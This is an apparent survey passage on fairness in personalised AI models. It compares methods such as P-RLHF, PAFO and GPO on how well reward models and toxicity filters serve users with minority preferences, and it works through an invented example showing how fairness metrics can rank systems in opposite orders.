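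In one case study by Cornelis and colleagues, a model predicted whether patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. Adding age and race improved accuracy slightly overall but reduced it by 2.2 points for non-white patients under 45. The researchers calculated that even with more than 13,000 test patients, no test could reliably establish a gain of 0.2 points for every group. Predicting the length of stay as a number made the test feasible. Toxicity ratings on a scale might also be easier to test than yes-or-no labels, depending on how much the gains vary between people.

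### Unequal treatment that individuals prefer

A guarantee for a group does not protect every member. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) proposes a condition for individuals. In its example, a university assigns job interviews to three equally qualified students, who each prefer a different employer. Individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues define it, requires all three to have similar chances of each interview, so the university can't give each student their favourite.

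Envy-freeness allows that solution but can be too strict. Suppose a fourth student with much lower grades wants the same interview as one of the others and gets no interview. The fourth student envies the other, but the decision is not necessarily unfair.

Preference-informed individual fairness allows both decisions. Let π(*i*) be the probabilities of each outcome for person *i*. For every other person *j*, there must be some alternative *p* that *i* could have received such that

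D(*p*, π(*j*)) ≤ *d*(*i*, *j*), and *i* likes π(*i*) at least as much as *p*.

D and *d* are the same distances as in individual fairness. Individual *i* must get something similar enough to what *j* gets, or something *i* likes at least as much.

Suppose *d* is 0.1 for two users of a toxicity filter, and only one of them objects to a comment. If the filter always shows the comment to the user who doesn't mind it, individual fairness lets the filter hide it from the other user at most 10% of the time. The preference-informed condition lets the filter hide it from the other user every time, because that user prefers this to having it hidden 10% of the time. *Preference-Informed Fairness* also adapts demographic parity to allow departures from parity that match people's preferences.

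Kim and colleagues warn that a decision-maker who must treat similar people alike may give everyone the outcome that the majority prefers. Their condition makes this unnecessary but still allows it. Any system that satisfies individual fairness or envy-freeness also satisfies the preference-informed version, so a shared filter still passes. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) includes a proof that individual fairness rules out envy among people in the same relevant category.

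### Applying the conditions to subjective tasks

The experiments described so far predict recorded facts, such as a diagnosis or a death. For a subjective task, one can keep both fair-use conditions and calculate error rates from each user's own label:

R_g(*h*) = P(*h*(*x*, *g*) ≠ *y*ᵤ | user *u* belongs to *g*).

Groups can then be based on opinions as well as demographics. The choice matters, as the previous section's invented example of a large and a small demographic group shows:

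| Group | Share of users | Accuracy, shared | Accuracy, personalised | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group, usually agree with majority | 72% | 75% | 74% | −1 |
| Large group, dissenters | 18% | 55% | 68% | 13 |
| Small group, usually agree with majority | 8% | 75% | 54% | −21 |
| Small group, dissenters | 2% | 55% | 48% | −7 |

A developer who only compares dissenters with other users will see dissenters gain 11 points on average and miss the seven-point loss for dissenters in the small group. Finding that loss requires testing the combined groups, which need the most data.

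Using the shared model for groups that personalisation harms would remove the losses, but the system has to know who belongs to which group. It can ask users their age, but it can identify dissenters only from their labels. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) aims to avoid harm without access to sensitive attributes, which might suit groups that users aren't asked about when they register. Developers should also test on different labels from those they use to assign users to opinion groups. Otherwise, a labelling mistake that makes someone look like a dissenter also improves the test results of any model that departs from the majority.

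Inconsistent labels make gains harder to detect. If a share *p* of labels are random slips between two answers, the measured difference in accuracy is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*p*. With 15% slips, a gain of five points appears as 3.5. Since the required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the gain, the developer needs about twice as many people. Collecting more labels from the same few annotators only partly substitutes for adding people, because one person's labels are not independent evidence about a group.

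People within a group can also want different things. In the earlier example of the tied comment, four of five younger users found it toxic, and a filter personalised by age hid it from all five. If the generic filter would have shown it, personalisation cuts the younger group's errors from four to one, and the group would not want the older users' predictions, so both conditions hold. But the filter hides a comment the fifth younger user wanted to see, and that user would prefer the older group's filter. Suriyakumar and colleagues state that fair use does not guarantee a benefit to each individual.

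A more basic problem is that the conditions use accuracy to represent what people want. Joren and colleagues note that this fails even in medicine, where a patient might prefer an inaccurate prediction of organ failure because it affects their chance of a transplant. On subjective tasks, it can fail simply because people mind some errors more than others. Suppose one filter misses two insults and wrongly hides eight harmless comments, while another misses seven insults and wrongly hides nothing. The second makes fewer errors, seven against ten, but someone who minds a missed insult three times as much as a wrongly hidden comment would choose the first.

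The conditions work with other measures of performance, so a developer can give the two kinds of error different weights, but users will disagree about the weights. A more direct test would let users try the generic and personalised versions without knowing which is which, and ask which they would keep. This would also show whether users think the benefit is worth giving up the personal information it requires.

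## How well personalised models serve users with minority preferences

A personalised model can serve a user badly even when its input identifies that user. To give someone with minority preferences a better answer than the majority's, it has to learn what that person wants from data that mostly record what other people want. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in reward models.

### Why common preferences dominate training

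Developers train an ordinary reward model on pairs of answers by minimising

−E[log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))].

Here *y*⁺ is the answer that an annotator chose for prompt *x*, *y*⁻ is the one they rejected, and E is the average over all comparisons in the data. The σ term is the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's actual choice, so the loss falls as the model makes those choices more likely. The personalised version only adds the user:

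−E[log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺, *u*) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻, *u*))].

In practice, *u* may be an identification number, some of the user's earlier choices, or both.

With unlimited comparisons from every user and a flexible enough model, the loss in the second formula is lowest when the model fits each user separately. The formula therefore doesn't favour the majority in itself. But real datasets hold few comparisons per user, so the model has to infer the rest of each user's preferences from what it has learned from everyone else.

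Suppose 85 users always prefer brief answers and 15 always prefer detailed ones, and the model gives each answer a shared score plus an adjustment for each user. Before the adjustments have changed much, the shared scores favour brief answers by about 1.73, since σ(1.73) is about 85%. The model then predicts well for users who prefer brief answers, even if it has learned nothing about them. For a user who prefers detailed answers, it must learn an adjustment of more than 1.73 towards detailed answers to predict the right choice, and only 15 users provide evidence for that adjustment.

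In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested three existing personalised methods and found that all three were less accurate for users with less common preferences. Their explanation is that common preferences give the model more frequent and more consistent signals during training, so it can neglect rare ones even if its design allows for them.

### Eight methods and one minority user

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods. Two of them don't personalise at all: an off-the-shelf reward model, and a "vanilla" one trained on everyone's comparisons together. The other six work as follows:

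- The conditional model receives the user's identification number as part of the prompt.
- The individual method trains a separate reward model for each user.
- The retrieval method shows a language model three of the user's earlier choices on similar prompts.
- Variational preference learning (VPL) infers a hidden description of the user from their earlier choices.
- Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains a model to predict new choices from a few examples.
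- P-RLHF, which Li, Lipton and Liu (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, introduced, learns a list of numbers that represents each user. Its loss is a weighted sum of two parts, one for the specific user and one for a generic user.

The three datasets differ in how much their users disagree:

| Dataset | Users | Comparisons with any disagreement | Share of a user's choices that match the majority's |
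|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 real annotators | 49% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 33–93% |

P-SOUPS gives its users opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. In TL;DR, annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as stand-ins for people.

Dong and colleagues count someone as a minority user if they disagree with the majority's choice more than half the time, so the people in Balayn's thesis who disagreed with the majority 30–40% of the time would not qualify. Nobody in TL;DR or P-SOUPS qualifies either. In Personal-LLM, only user 8 does, whose choices match the majority's 33% of the time.

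On P-SOUPS, with all the training data, P-RLHF correctly predicted 86% of users' choices, the individual models 80%, the conditional model 50% and the vanilla model 49%. The widely quoted 36-point difference between methods matches the gap between P-RLHF and the conditional model. The conditional model is told who the user is but scored only one point higher than the vanilla model, so that information alone can make almost no difference. On TL;DR, where the users are real, P-RLHF predicted 68% of choices, compared with 64% for the vanilla model.

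The averages say little about user 8, so the next table separates that user from the other seven.

| Method | Average for other seven users | Lowest of the other seven | User 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 77% | 58% | 35% |
| Conditional | 79% | 69% | 36% |
| VPL | 77% | 58% | 35% |
| P-RLHF | 88% | 83% | 57% |
| Individual | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| GPO | 71% | 46% | 81% |

P-RLHF was the most accurate method for seven of the eight users but only slightly better than chance for user 8. The individual models were twice as accurate as the vanilla model for user 8, since nobody else's preferences could affect them, but they were two and five percentage points less accurate than it for two other users. GPO was the most accurate for user 8 but did worse than chance for two of the others. VPL has exactly the same accuracy as the vanilla model for all eight users, so either it learned nothing about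 them or one row of results was copied from the other.

If each user counts as a group, P-RLHF meets the no-harm condition relative to the vanilla model, but the individual models don't. A developer who relied on that condition alone would choose P-RLHF, even though it serves the minority user worse than the individual models do.

GPO also adapted well to new users on Personal-LLM. With 30 comparisons from a new user, it reached 83% accuracy, close to the 85% reached by an individual model trained on the full dataset. The reward model of the most similar existing user reached 73%, no better than the vanilla model's 74%.

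### Losses on safety and reasoning

Training a reward model on users' preferences can make it worse at other things, an effect Dong and colleagues call the personalisation tax. They started with a reward model that scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons in which one answer is known to be better. They then trained it further on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench again.

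| Trained on | Method | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Vanilla | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS | Conditional | 70% | 54% |
| P-SOUPS | Individual | 82% | 77% |
| Personal-LLM | Vanilla | 83% | 75% |
| Personal-LLM | Conditional | 83% | 75% |
| Personal-LLM | Individual | 88% | 83% |
| TL;DR | Vanilla | 87% | 83% |
| TL;DR | Conditional | 93% | 83% |
| TL;DR | Individual | 93% | 84% |

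According to the paper's abstract, personalisation can cause "up to 20% safety misalignment", but the damage seems to come from further training on these preferences, and personalising reduced it. On P-SOUPS, the safety score fell by 22 points for the vanilla model, which isn't personalised, and by ten for the individual models. One possible reason is that the pooled P-SOUPS comparisons contradict one another, so a model that can't separate the users mostly learns noise, which displaces what it learned before. Even the individual models became less safe, so developers should test safety again after any training of this kind.

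### PAFO and Pareto improvement

A developer can help minority users by giving their comparisons more weight, but this may make the model less accurate for the majority. Zhao and colleagues look for a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. If U(*g*) is how well the new model serves group *g*, and U₀(*g*) is the same for the old model, they require

U(*g*) ≥ U₀(*g*) for every group, and U(*g*) > U₀(*g*) for at least one.

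This resembles the no-harm condition, except that any model can be the baseline and some group has to gain. They define Pareto fairness as the state in which no such improvement is possible. A very unequal model can meet this definition. For example, a model that serves a minority badly counts as fair if the only way to help that minority is to make the model slightly less accurate for the majority.

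Their method, PAFO, has four steps:

1. Train a personalised reward model on all the data. It receives a learned representation of each user together with some of that user's earlier choices, and it tends to follow the majority.
2. Make copies of this model and train each one further on a single minority group, which turns it into a specialist for that group.
3. Start a final model, the student, from one of the minority specialists. For every comparison in the training data, the specialist for that user's group acts as teacher.
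4. Train the student on a weighted sum of two losses: the ordinary loss on the user's actual choice, and a loss for departing from the teacher's probability that the user would make that choice.

For example, if the teacher puts the chosen answer ahead by 1.5, it gives that choice a probability of 82%, and the student is trained to match that probability. The trained student needs no group labels, but it still needs input that identifies the user.

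The student gets the strongest push where it lags furthest behind a teacher. Zhao and colleagues show that each comparison in effect has the weight

(*t* − *s*) / (1 − *s*),

where *t* and *s* are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the user's actual choice. If the teacher is at 90% and the student at 60%, the weight is 0.75. If the student is already at 88%, it is 0.17. The proof that this helps every group assumes that a teacher is never less confident than the student in the right choice, which will sometimes be false for individual comparisons.

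### Results on two simulated populations

For Personal-LLM, Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 users, each with 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing. A user's support rate is the average share of other users who would make the same choices. The 15 users with the lowest support rates form the minority.

The other dataset, DSP, contains answers in five styles, and each of 500 simulated users always wants one of them. Academic style is the choice of 60% of users, and business style of 25%. The minority are the users who want the entertainment, literary or plain style, at 5% each.

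| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalised | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| VPL | 50.33% | 86.71% | 30.91% | 77.18% |
| GPO | 34.00% | 88.82% | 33.73% | 78.22% |
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| P-RLHF with a penalty for inequality | 71.33% | 90.06% | 69.13% | 78.98% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on the minority | 73.33% | 90.12% | 72.73% | 76.38% |
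| PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 74.47% | 78.72% |

Some minority accuracies are far below the 50% expected from random guessing, as one would expect from a model that applies the majority's taste to everyone. In DSP, a model that always ranked the academic style first, business second and the other three in some fixed order would get about 25% of the minority's comparisons right.

Two personalised methods, VPL and GPO, served the Personal-LLM minority worse than the unpersonalised model did. GPO scored only 34%, although it had been the best method for the minority user in the experiments by Dong and colleagues. The two teams used different language models and very different amounts of data per user, so a method that serves minorities well in one setting may not do so in another. P-RLHF, by contrast, greatly raised minority accuracy on both datasets before a fairness method was added.

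PAFO has the highest minority accuracy on both datasets. On DSP, it is not strictly a Pareto improvement over the unpersonalised model, because majority accuracy fell from 78.76% to 78.72%. That difference is three or four comparisons out of about 8,500, so it is not evidence of harm. The version of P-RLHF with an inequality penalty is a Pareto improvement on DSP, but its minority accuracy is five points lower than PAFO's. PAFO builds on plain P-RLHF and is more accurate than it for both groups on both datasets.

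Some of PAFO's leads are also small. The Personal-LLM minority has only 300 test comparisons, and PAFO got five more of them right than a version of P-RLHF that gave the minority extra weight. Zhao and colleagues multiplied the minority's losses by at most 1.3, which raises a 15% minority's share of the total weight to only about 19%. Larger weights might have helped the minority more, while making results somewhat worse for the majority.

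PAFO is still less accurate for minority users than the specialist models from the second step. On comparisons from their own minority group, the specialists were 86.67% accurate on Personal-LLM and 82.73% on DSP, 12 and 8 percentage points higher than PAFO. On the majority's comparisons in DSP, the specialists' accuracy fell to 49.41%.

Zhao and colleagues reject keeping several models because it takes more resources and because developers often don't know which group a user belongs to. The second reason doesn't apply to their own experiment, where every test user also appeared in the training data with a known group. Sending each user to the specialist model for their group would have given the minority those higher accuracies and left the majority with the accuracy of plain P-RLHF. The objection holds for new users, but PAFO has no learned representation of them either. In *Learning from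 Personal Preferences*, by contrast, Jiang, Ustun and Hullman (2024) propose an algorithm that trains an ensemble with a specialised model for each segment of the population. They also propose personalised error metrics, which require a system to perform well across users who differ.

### Coefficient of variation, Gini and slope

Zhao and colleagues also measure inequality between individual users. Let *aᵤ* be the model's accuracy for user *u*, *N* the number of users, and μ and *s* the mean and standard deviation of the accuracies.

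- The coefficient of variation is *s*/μ.
- The Gini coefficient is Σ|*aᵤ* − *aᵥ*| / (2*N*²μ), where the sum runs over all pairs of users. It is half the average difference between two users, as a share of the mean.
- The slope is that of the straight line that best predicts a user's accuracy from their support rate.

All three are zero when every user gets the same accuracy.

| Method | Personal-LLM: variation | Gini | Slope | DSP: variation | Gini | Slope |
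|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpersonalised | 0.192 | 0.102 | 0.771 | 0.274 | 0.142 | 0.678 |
| P-RLHF | 0.146 | 0.078 | 0.518 | 0.151 | 0.082 | 0.236 |
| P-RLHF with extra weight | 0.136 | 0.074 | 0.467 | 0.137 | 0.076 | 0.169 |
| PAFO | 0.133 | 0.070 | 0.419 | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.170 |

The slope is the easiest measure to interpret. On Personal-LLM, when a user's support rate is ten points lower, accuracy is on average 7.7 points lower with the unpersonalised model and 4.2 points lower with PAFO. Unlike the other two measures, the slope shows whether a model is less accurate for users with lower support rates. A model that was inaccurate for a random selection of users could have a high Gini coefficient and a slope of zero.

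The coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient count every user equally, whereas Balayn's opinion-exclusion metric counts every group equally. The earlier filter, which was right 80% of the time for 90 users and 40% of the time for ten dissenters, has an unfairness of 0.28 on Balayn's metric, a coefficient of variation of 0.16 and a Gini coefficient of 0.05. With only one dissenter among 100 users, Balayn's figure would stay the same, but the coefficient of variation would drop to 0.05. The user-level measures can therefore change little even when a model serves a tiny minority very badly.

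These measures are also sensitive to chance when each user has few test comparisons. If every DSP user had the same underlying accuracy of 78%, chance alone would produce a coefficient of variation of about 0.12 across their results on 20 comparisons each. PAFO's coefficient is 0.131, so most of the remaining inequality on that measure may be noise. Like Balayn's metric, these measures can also reward levelling down, so Zhao and colleagues advise reading them alongside accuracy.

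### What simulated users leave out

The preferences in the P-SOUPS, Personal-LLM and DSP datasets all come from simulated users, so most of the evidence that personalisation methods help users with minority preferences does not come from real people. These simulated users never contradict themselves, which makes them easier to predict than real users.

The minority users' preferences are also unusually simple. Everyone in the literary group of DSP wants a literary style for every question, including how to find a job. In PAFO's version of Personal-LLM, each user is a weighted mixture of ten reward models, but PAFO draws the weights so that nearly all the weight usually falls on one model. The 15 minority users therefore probably share only one or two tastes, which are much easier to learn than 15 separate ones. A simulated user's unusual preferences may also just reflect a poor reward model.

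Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume stable preferences and did not check their results with people. Real conversations are also harder to learn from than synthetic ones. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* reports that annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the user traits a model had inferred when the conversations were real.

*P-GenRM* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences between chatbot answers. It grouped users with similar personas, and some groups were much larger than others. The model's accuracy was 65.32% over all comparisons and 65.21% when every group counted equally, so it served small groups about as well as large ones. But a small group does not necessarily disagree with the majority. If its members make the same choices as most people on most prompts, a model could serve them well without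 learning anything particular to them.

### When conditioning on the user helps

Personalisation should help more when people disagree more. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) analyses when personalisation is worth the extra data. If everyone agrees, a model that distinguishes between users has no advantage and will generally need more training data to be as accurate as one that doesn't, because it has to learn that the distinctions don't matter.

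They also derive a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. Suppose *m* annotators each judge *n* comparisons. When *m* is large, the limit is roughly

√(2*c*(*W*/*n* + *B*)/*m*),

where *W* is how much the error varies between one person's comparisons, *B* is how much the average error varies between people, and *c* depends on the desired certainty. More comparisons per person reduce only the *W* term. Disagreement between people stays in *B*, and only more people can reduce its effect. For a fixed budget, the formula favours a single comparison from each of as many people as possible. That is awkward for personalisation, since one comparison reveals very little about the person who made it.

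Their solution is to learn criteria from everyone and weights from each user:

*r*(*x*, *y*, *u*) = Σ *wᵤₖ* φₖ(*x*, *y*).

Each φₖ measures some quality of an answer, such as brevity, and the weight *wᵤₖ* is how much user *u* likes or dislikes it. The annotators' comparisons determine the qualities. For a new user, the system keeps the qualities fixed and estimates only that user's weights.

Barreto and colleagues tested a personalised model on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 qualities, such as length or the number of adverbs. With ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model predicted about 70% of their choices, and it needed only 30 to adapt well. As users became more alike, the unpersonalised baseline caught up. In a harder test, existing reward models served as the simulated users, and the method matched or beat the baselines in most cases.

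This design suits minorities who judge by common criteria but weight them unusually. If most people like brevity and a few dislike it, everyone's comparisons help the model recognise brevity, and it only has to learn a negative weight for the few. It works less well for people who care about something nobody else notices, because the model may never learn to measure it. The simulation doesn't test that case, since all its users judge by the same 13 qualities. The results are also averages over new users, so they don't show whether the most unusual ones benefited.

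### Judges that imitate one expert

A language model that acts as a judge can also imitate a particular person. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,109 scores that human experts gave to 307 product ideas, which language models had generated from patents. On many criteria, the experts gave the same score hardly more often than they would by chance.

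The researchers then gave a model up to nine scored examples and asked it to predict a particular expert's score for a new idea. An aggregate judge saw examples from other experts, while a personalised judge saw examples from that expert. One test compared the set of ideas the judge scored above its median with the set the expert scored above theirs, dividing the number of ideas in both sets by the number in at least one. Another measured what share of the expert's top half of ideas were also in the judge's top half.

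| Criterion | Above median: aggregate | Above median: personalised | Top half: aggregate | Top half: personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Technical validity | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Innovativeness | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Need for the product | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Market size | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

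Personalised judges mostly did better, and not only because they learned how strict each expert was. Both tests in the table compare ideas scored by the same expert or judge, so an expert's general strictness has little effect on the results. Strictness does seem to explain one example, in which an expert gave an idea 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, the personalised judge also gave it 2, and the aggregate judge gave it 4.

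Personalisation did worse on innovativeness. The experts agreed on that criterion more than on most others, at least in language processing and materials chemistry, so other people's examples may have been about as informative as the expert's own. This explanation fits the analysis by Barreto and colleagues, but it can't explain the result for competitive advantage, where experts barely agreed and personalisation still made little difference. Perhaps the experts applied that criterion inconsistently.

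Hirota and colleagues do not report separate results for the experts who disagreed most with the others, so the benefit for dissenters is uncertain. It is also uncertain when a language model judges personalised answers for a user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, model judges rated such answers more highly than people did, and several rated answers higher just for mentioning something about the user, which made almost no difference to the human raters.

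### Clustering annotators who agree

A system could also pool the data of people who judge alike. *Beyond Majority Voting* describes a way to find them from their labels alone:

1. For each pair of annotators, calculate how much they agree on the items both have labelled, after allowing for chance.
2. Divide the annotators into a few clusters, usually three, so that people who agree end up together.
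3. Give each item one label per cluster, by a vote among the cluster's members.
4. Train a model to predict every cluster's label.

This helps when some people have labelled very little. In a dataset of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, one of the 11 annotators supplied 46% of the labels and another supplied 4%, which is too few labels to train a good model of that person alone.

The paper covers 40 datasets, but clustering applied to only 15 of them, because in the rest every annotator could be a separate cluster. In 11 of the 15, a vote among models of clusters beat a vote among models of individual annotators. The comparison with majority labels is less reliable. On the Nigerian Pidgin data, training on majority labels gave a macro F1 score of 23.5, and the best cluster method scored 71.8. But a model that called every post negative would score about 24, so the baseline had probably learned nothing.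 The majority-label scores for Mozambican Portuguese posts and for English hate speech also almost exactly match those of a model that always chooses the most common label.

More importantly for minorities, the system ends with a vote among the clusters' predictions, and the researchers score the result against the majority label. The system can predict a dissenting cluster's labels perfectly, but the other clusters can then outvote it, which improves the score. A platform could instead show each reader the prediction for their own cluster, once they had labelled enough comments to be placed in one. Dissenters would then depend on being grouped with people who share their views. The 11 Nigerian Pidgin annotators were split into three clusters of three, three and five, and anyone who disagreed with the rest of their cluster was outvoted in step 3.

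## Three systems compared on every fairness metric

Fairness metrics can rank the same systems in opposite orders. The reason is easier to see in an invented example, because its accuracies are exact and its users never mislabel anything.

Suppose a toxicity filter has 100 users, 50 in demographic group A and 50 in group B. In each group, 40 users are majority-minded, meaning that they agree with the majority label on every comment. The other ten are dissenters, who reject the majority label on 30% of comments. The developer can choose between three systems:

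- System S gives everyone the majority answer.
- System P personalises its answers. It had fewer labels from group B to learn from, so it is less accurate for that group.
- System C gives majority-minded users the answers from S and dissenters the answers from P.

The table gives each system's accuracy on users' own labels.

| Users | Number | S | P | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, majority-minded | 40 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
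| A, dissenters | 10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B, majority-minded | 40 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| B, dissenters | 10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

P makes some mistakes about majority-minded users because it has to estimate their opinions too, and it sometimes predicts a disagreement that isn't there.

### Opposite rankings

| Metric | S | P | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.97 | C |
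| Gap between A and B | 0 | 0.052 | 0.020 | S |
| Gap between majority-minded users and dissenters | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | P |
| Standard deviation across users | 0.120 | 0.049 | 0.064 | P |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.128 | 0.053 | 0.066 | P |
| Gini coefficient | 0.051 | 0.025 | 0.026 | P |
| Accuracy for the worst-served users | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | P and C |

The gap between A and B is demographic parity applied to accuracy instead of outputs. S gets a perfect score because it fails the same number of dissenters in each group. Comparing users who agree with the majority to dissenters reverses the ranking of S and P, as happened with the two models of the Wikipedia comments.

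With two opinion groups, Balayn's opinion-exclusion score is the gap divided by √2, which gives 0.21 for S, 0.07 for P and 0.11 for C. The slope that Zhao and colleagues use ranks the systems the same way, because a line fitted to only two kinds of user passes through both averages, so a larger gap gives a steeper slope.

Some metrics can't be calculated from these accuracies alone. S passes demographic parity of outputs and individual fairness, as any shared filter does. To check P and C on these two metrics, the developer would need to know which comments each user sees. Equalised odds requires separate error rates for toxic and harmless comments.

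Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, offer a way to see what a group comparison leaves out. They measure inequality with a family of indices from economics that split exactly into a part between groups and a part within them. One of these indices is half the squared coefficient of variation. If each user's accuracy counts as the benefit they receive, the split looks like this:

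| | S | P | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total inequality | 0.0081 | 0.0014 | 0.0022 |
| Share between A and B | 0% | 28% | 2% |
| Share between majority-minded users and dissenters | 100% | 66% | 88% |

All of the inequality in S is within A and B, so comparing the two groups doesn't detect it. Speicher and colleagues prove that reducing only the inequality between groups can increase total inequality. When S replaces P, for example, the inequality between A and B disappears, but total inequality becomes almost six times as large.

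They also prove that dividing the groups further never reduces the inequality between groups. Here, if each of the four kinds of user were its own group, all of the inequality would be between groups, though real users differ within any such group.

### A more equal system that nobody would choose

C serves every user at least as well as P does, but P scores better on the standard deviation, the coefficient of variation, the Gini coefficient and the gap between opinion groups. Replacing C with P would be levelling down, because it would lower accuracy by three points for A's majority-minded users and by seven for B's without raising it for the dissenters.

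Reporting accuracy alongside inequality helps, but a developer also needs the accuracy for each kind of user to see that C is a Pareto improvement on both S and P. Balayn's general performance, which gives the two opinion groups equal weight, is 0.85 for S, 0.90 for P and 0.925 for C. From general performance and inequality alone, a developer would see that P is more equal and C more accurate, which looks like a trade-off. Neither S nor P is a Pareto improvement on the other, since each serves some users better.

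*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) proposes replacing strict equality with minimum acceptable levels of performance. If the developer required an accuracy of at least 0.75 for every user, S would fail while P and C would pass, and C would then rank first on mean accuracy. At 0.85, all three systems would fail because of the dissenters in B. Setting the minimum requires a judgement about how much error a user should have to accept.

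### The no-harm condition in groups A and B

The no-harm condition requires each group to do at least as well as it does under the generic model. The table gives the gain over that model in percentage points.

| Group | P | C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| B | −3.6 | 2.0 |
| A, majority-minded | −3 | 0 |
| A, dissenters | 20 | 20 |
| B, majority-minded | −7 | 0 |
| B, dissenters | 10 | 10 |

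System P fails for group B because the 40 users who share the majority view lose more in total than the ten dissenters gain. System C passes for both groups and for all four kinds of user.

P passes for group A even though 40 of its 50 members would be better off with S. Suriyakumar and colleagues say the condition means that a majority of the group prefers the personalised model, but their formula compares average error rates, so a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. This may be fair if the minority's need is greater, but most of group A would still prefer S.

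The accuracies above can't show whether P is envy-free. P had fewer labels to learn from for B than for A, so its predictions for A might suit B better than its predictions for B do.

A real developer would also have to estimate these gains from samples. Cornelis and colleagues calculate that with 100 people, one yes-or-no attribute and a target gain of one point, no test of a yes-or-no prediction can guarantee an error probability below 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. C's smaller gain, two points for group B, is easier to detect, but by their formula an error probability of 25% still requires at least 2,700 people in each group if each person supplies one label.

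### Finding the dissenters

System C is the best of the three only if the developer knows who dissents. Knowing whether someone belongs to group A or B doesn't help identify dissenters, because they make up a fifth of each group. Experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that demographics are also of little use for predicting new people's judgements in real data, so new users have to label some comments for the system.

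People also make mistakes when they label. If 10% of labels are mistakes, majority-minded users disagree with the majority label 10% of the time and dissenters 34% of the time. If the system asks each user for ten labels and treats anyone with at least three disagreements as a dissenter, it will on average misclassify about six of the 80 majority-minded users and six of the 20 dissenters. Measured against users' real opinions, C's mean accuracy falls only from 0.97 to about 0.96, which is still higher than that of S or P. But the missed dissenters get the majority answer, so accuracy for the worst-served users drops back to 0.70.

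Real users disagree with the majority at a range of rates, rather than falling into two kinds. If P's accuracy declines linearly as a user's disagreement rate rises from 0 to 30%, P is better than S for users in group A who disagree more than about 4% of the time. In group B, where P is weaker, the threshold is about 12%. A user who disagrees 10% of the time should therefore get P in group A and S in group B. A single threshold would give some users the worse system. About half of the annotators in the Wikipedia data disagreed around 15% of the time, not far above the threshold for group B.

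C resembles the participatory systems of Joren and colleagues, in which people choose whether to reveal an attribute such as age. Users know their age, but may not know how often they disagree with the majority, so they would have to label some comments before the system could show them whether personalisation was worthwhile.

Joren and colleagues assume that people reveal information when the benefit to them outweighs the effort. If people will label only for a gain of at least 15 points, A's dissenters will do it because they gain 20, but B's won't because they gain only ten. B's dissenters then stay with S, and the gap between A and B doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. Nobody is worse off than under S, but the people for whom personalisation works less well are also the least likely to supply the labels that could improve it.

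### When dissenters belong mostly to one group

The next table has more of the 20 dissenters in group B and fewer in group A. Each group still has 50 users, and accuracy for each kind of user is unchanged.

| Dissenters in A | Dissenters in B | Gap for S | Gap for P | Gap for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.052 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.048 | 0.068 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.062 |
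| 2 | 18 | 0.096 | 0.084 | 0.068 |

For S, the gap is 0.30 times the difference between the groups' shares of dissenters. If B has at least 14 of the 20 dissenters, the demographic comparison ranks C above S. If B has at least 17, it also ranks P above S, which makes S the least equal system, as it is in the opinion-based comparison.

This agreement requires dissent to be concentrated in one group, but that alone is not enough. Personalisation must also narrow the gap by more than its lower accuracy for one group widens it. If the dissenters are mostly in A, which P serves better, 14 dissenters in A are enough for P to rank above S.

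Even with 18 dissenters in B, the demographic comparison is incomplete. Under S, group A has an average accuracy of 0.988, but accuracy for its two dissenters is only 0.70. P also fails the no-harm condition for both groups in this case, by 2.1 points in A and 0.9 in B, although it now scores better than S on both kinds of equality metric.

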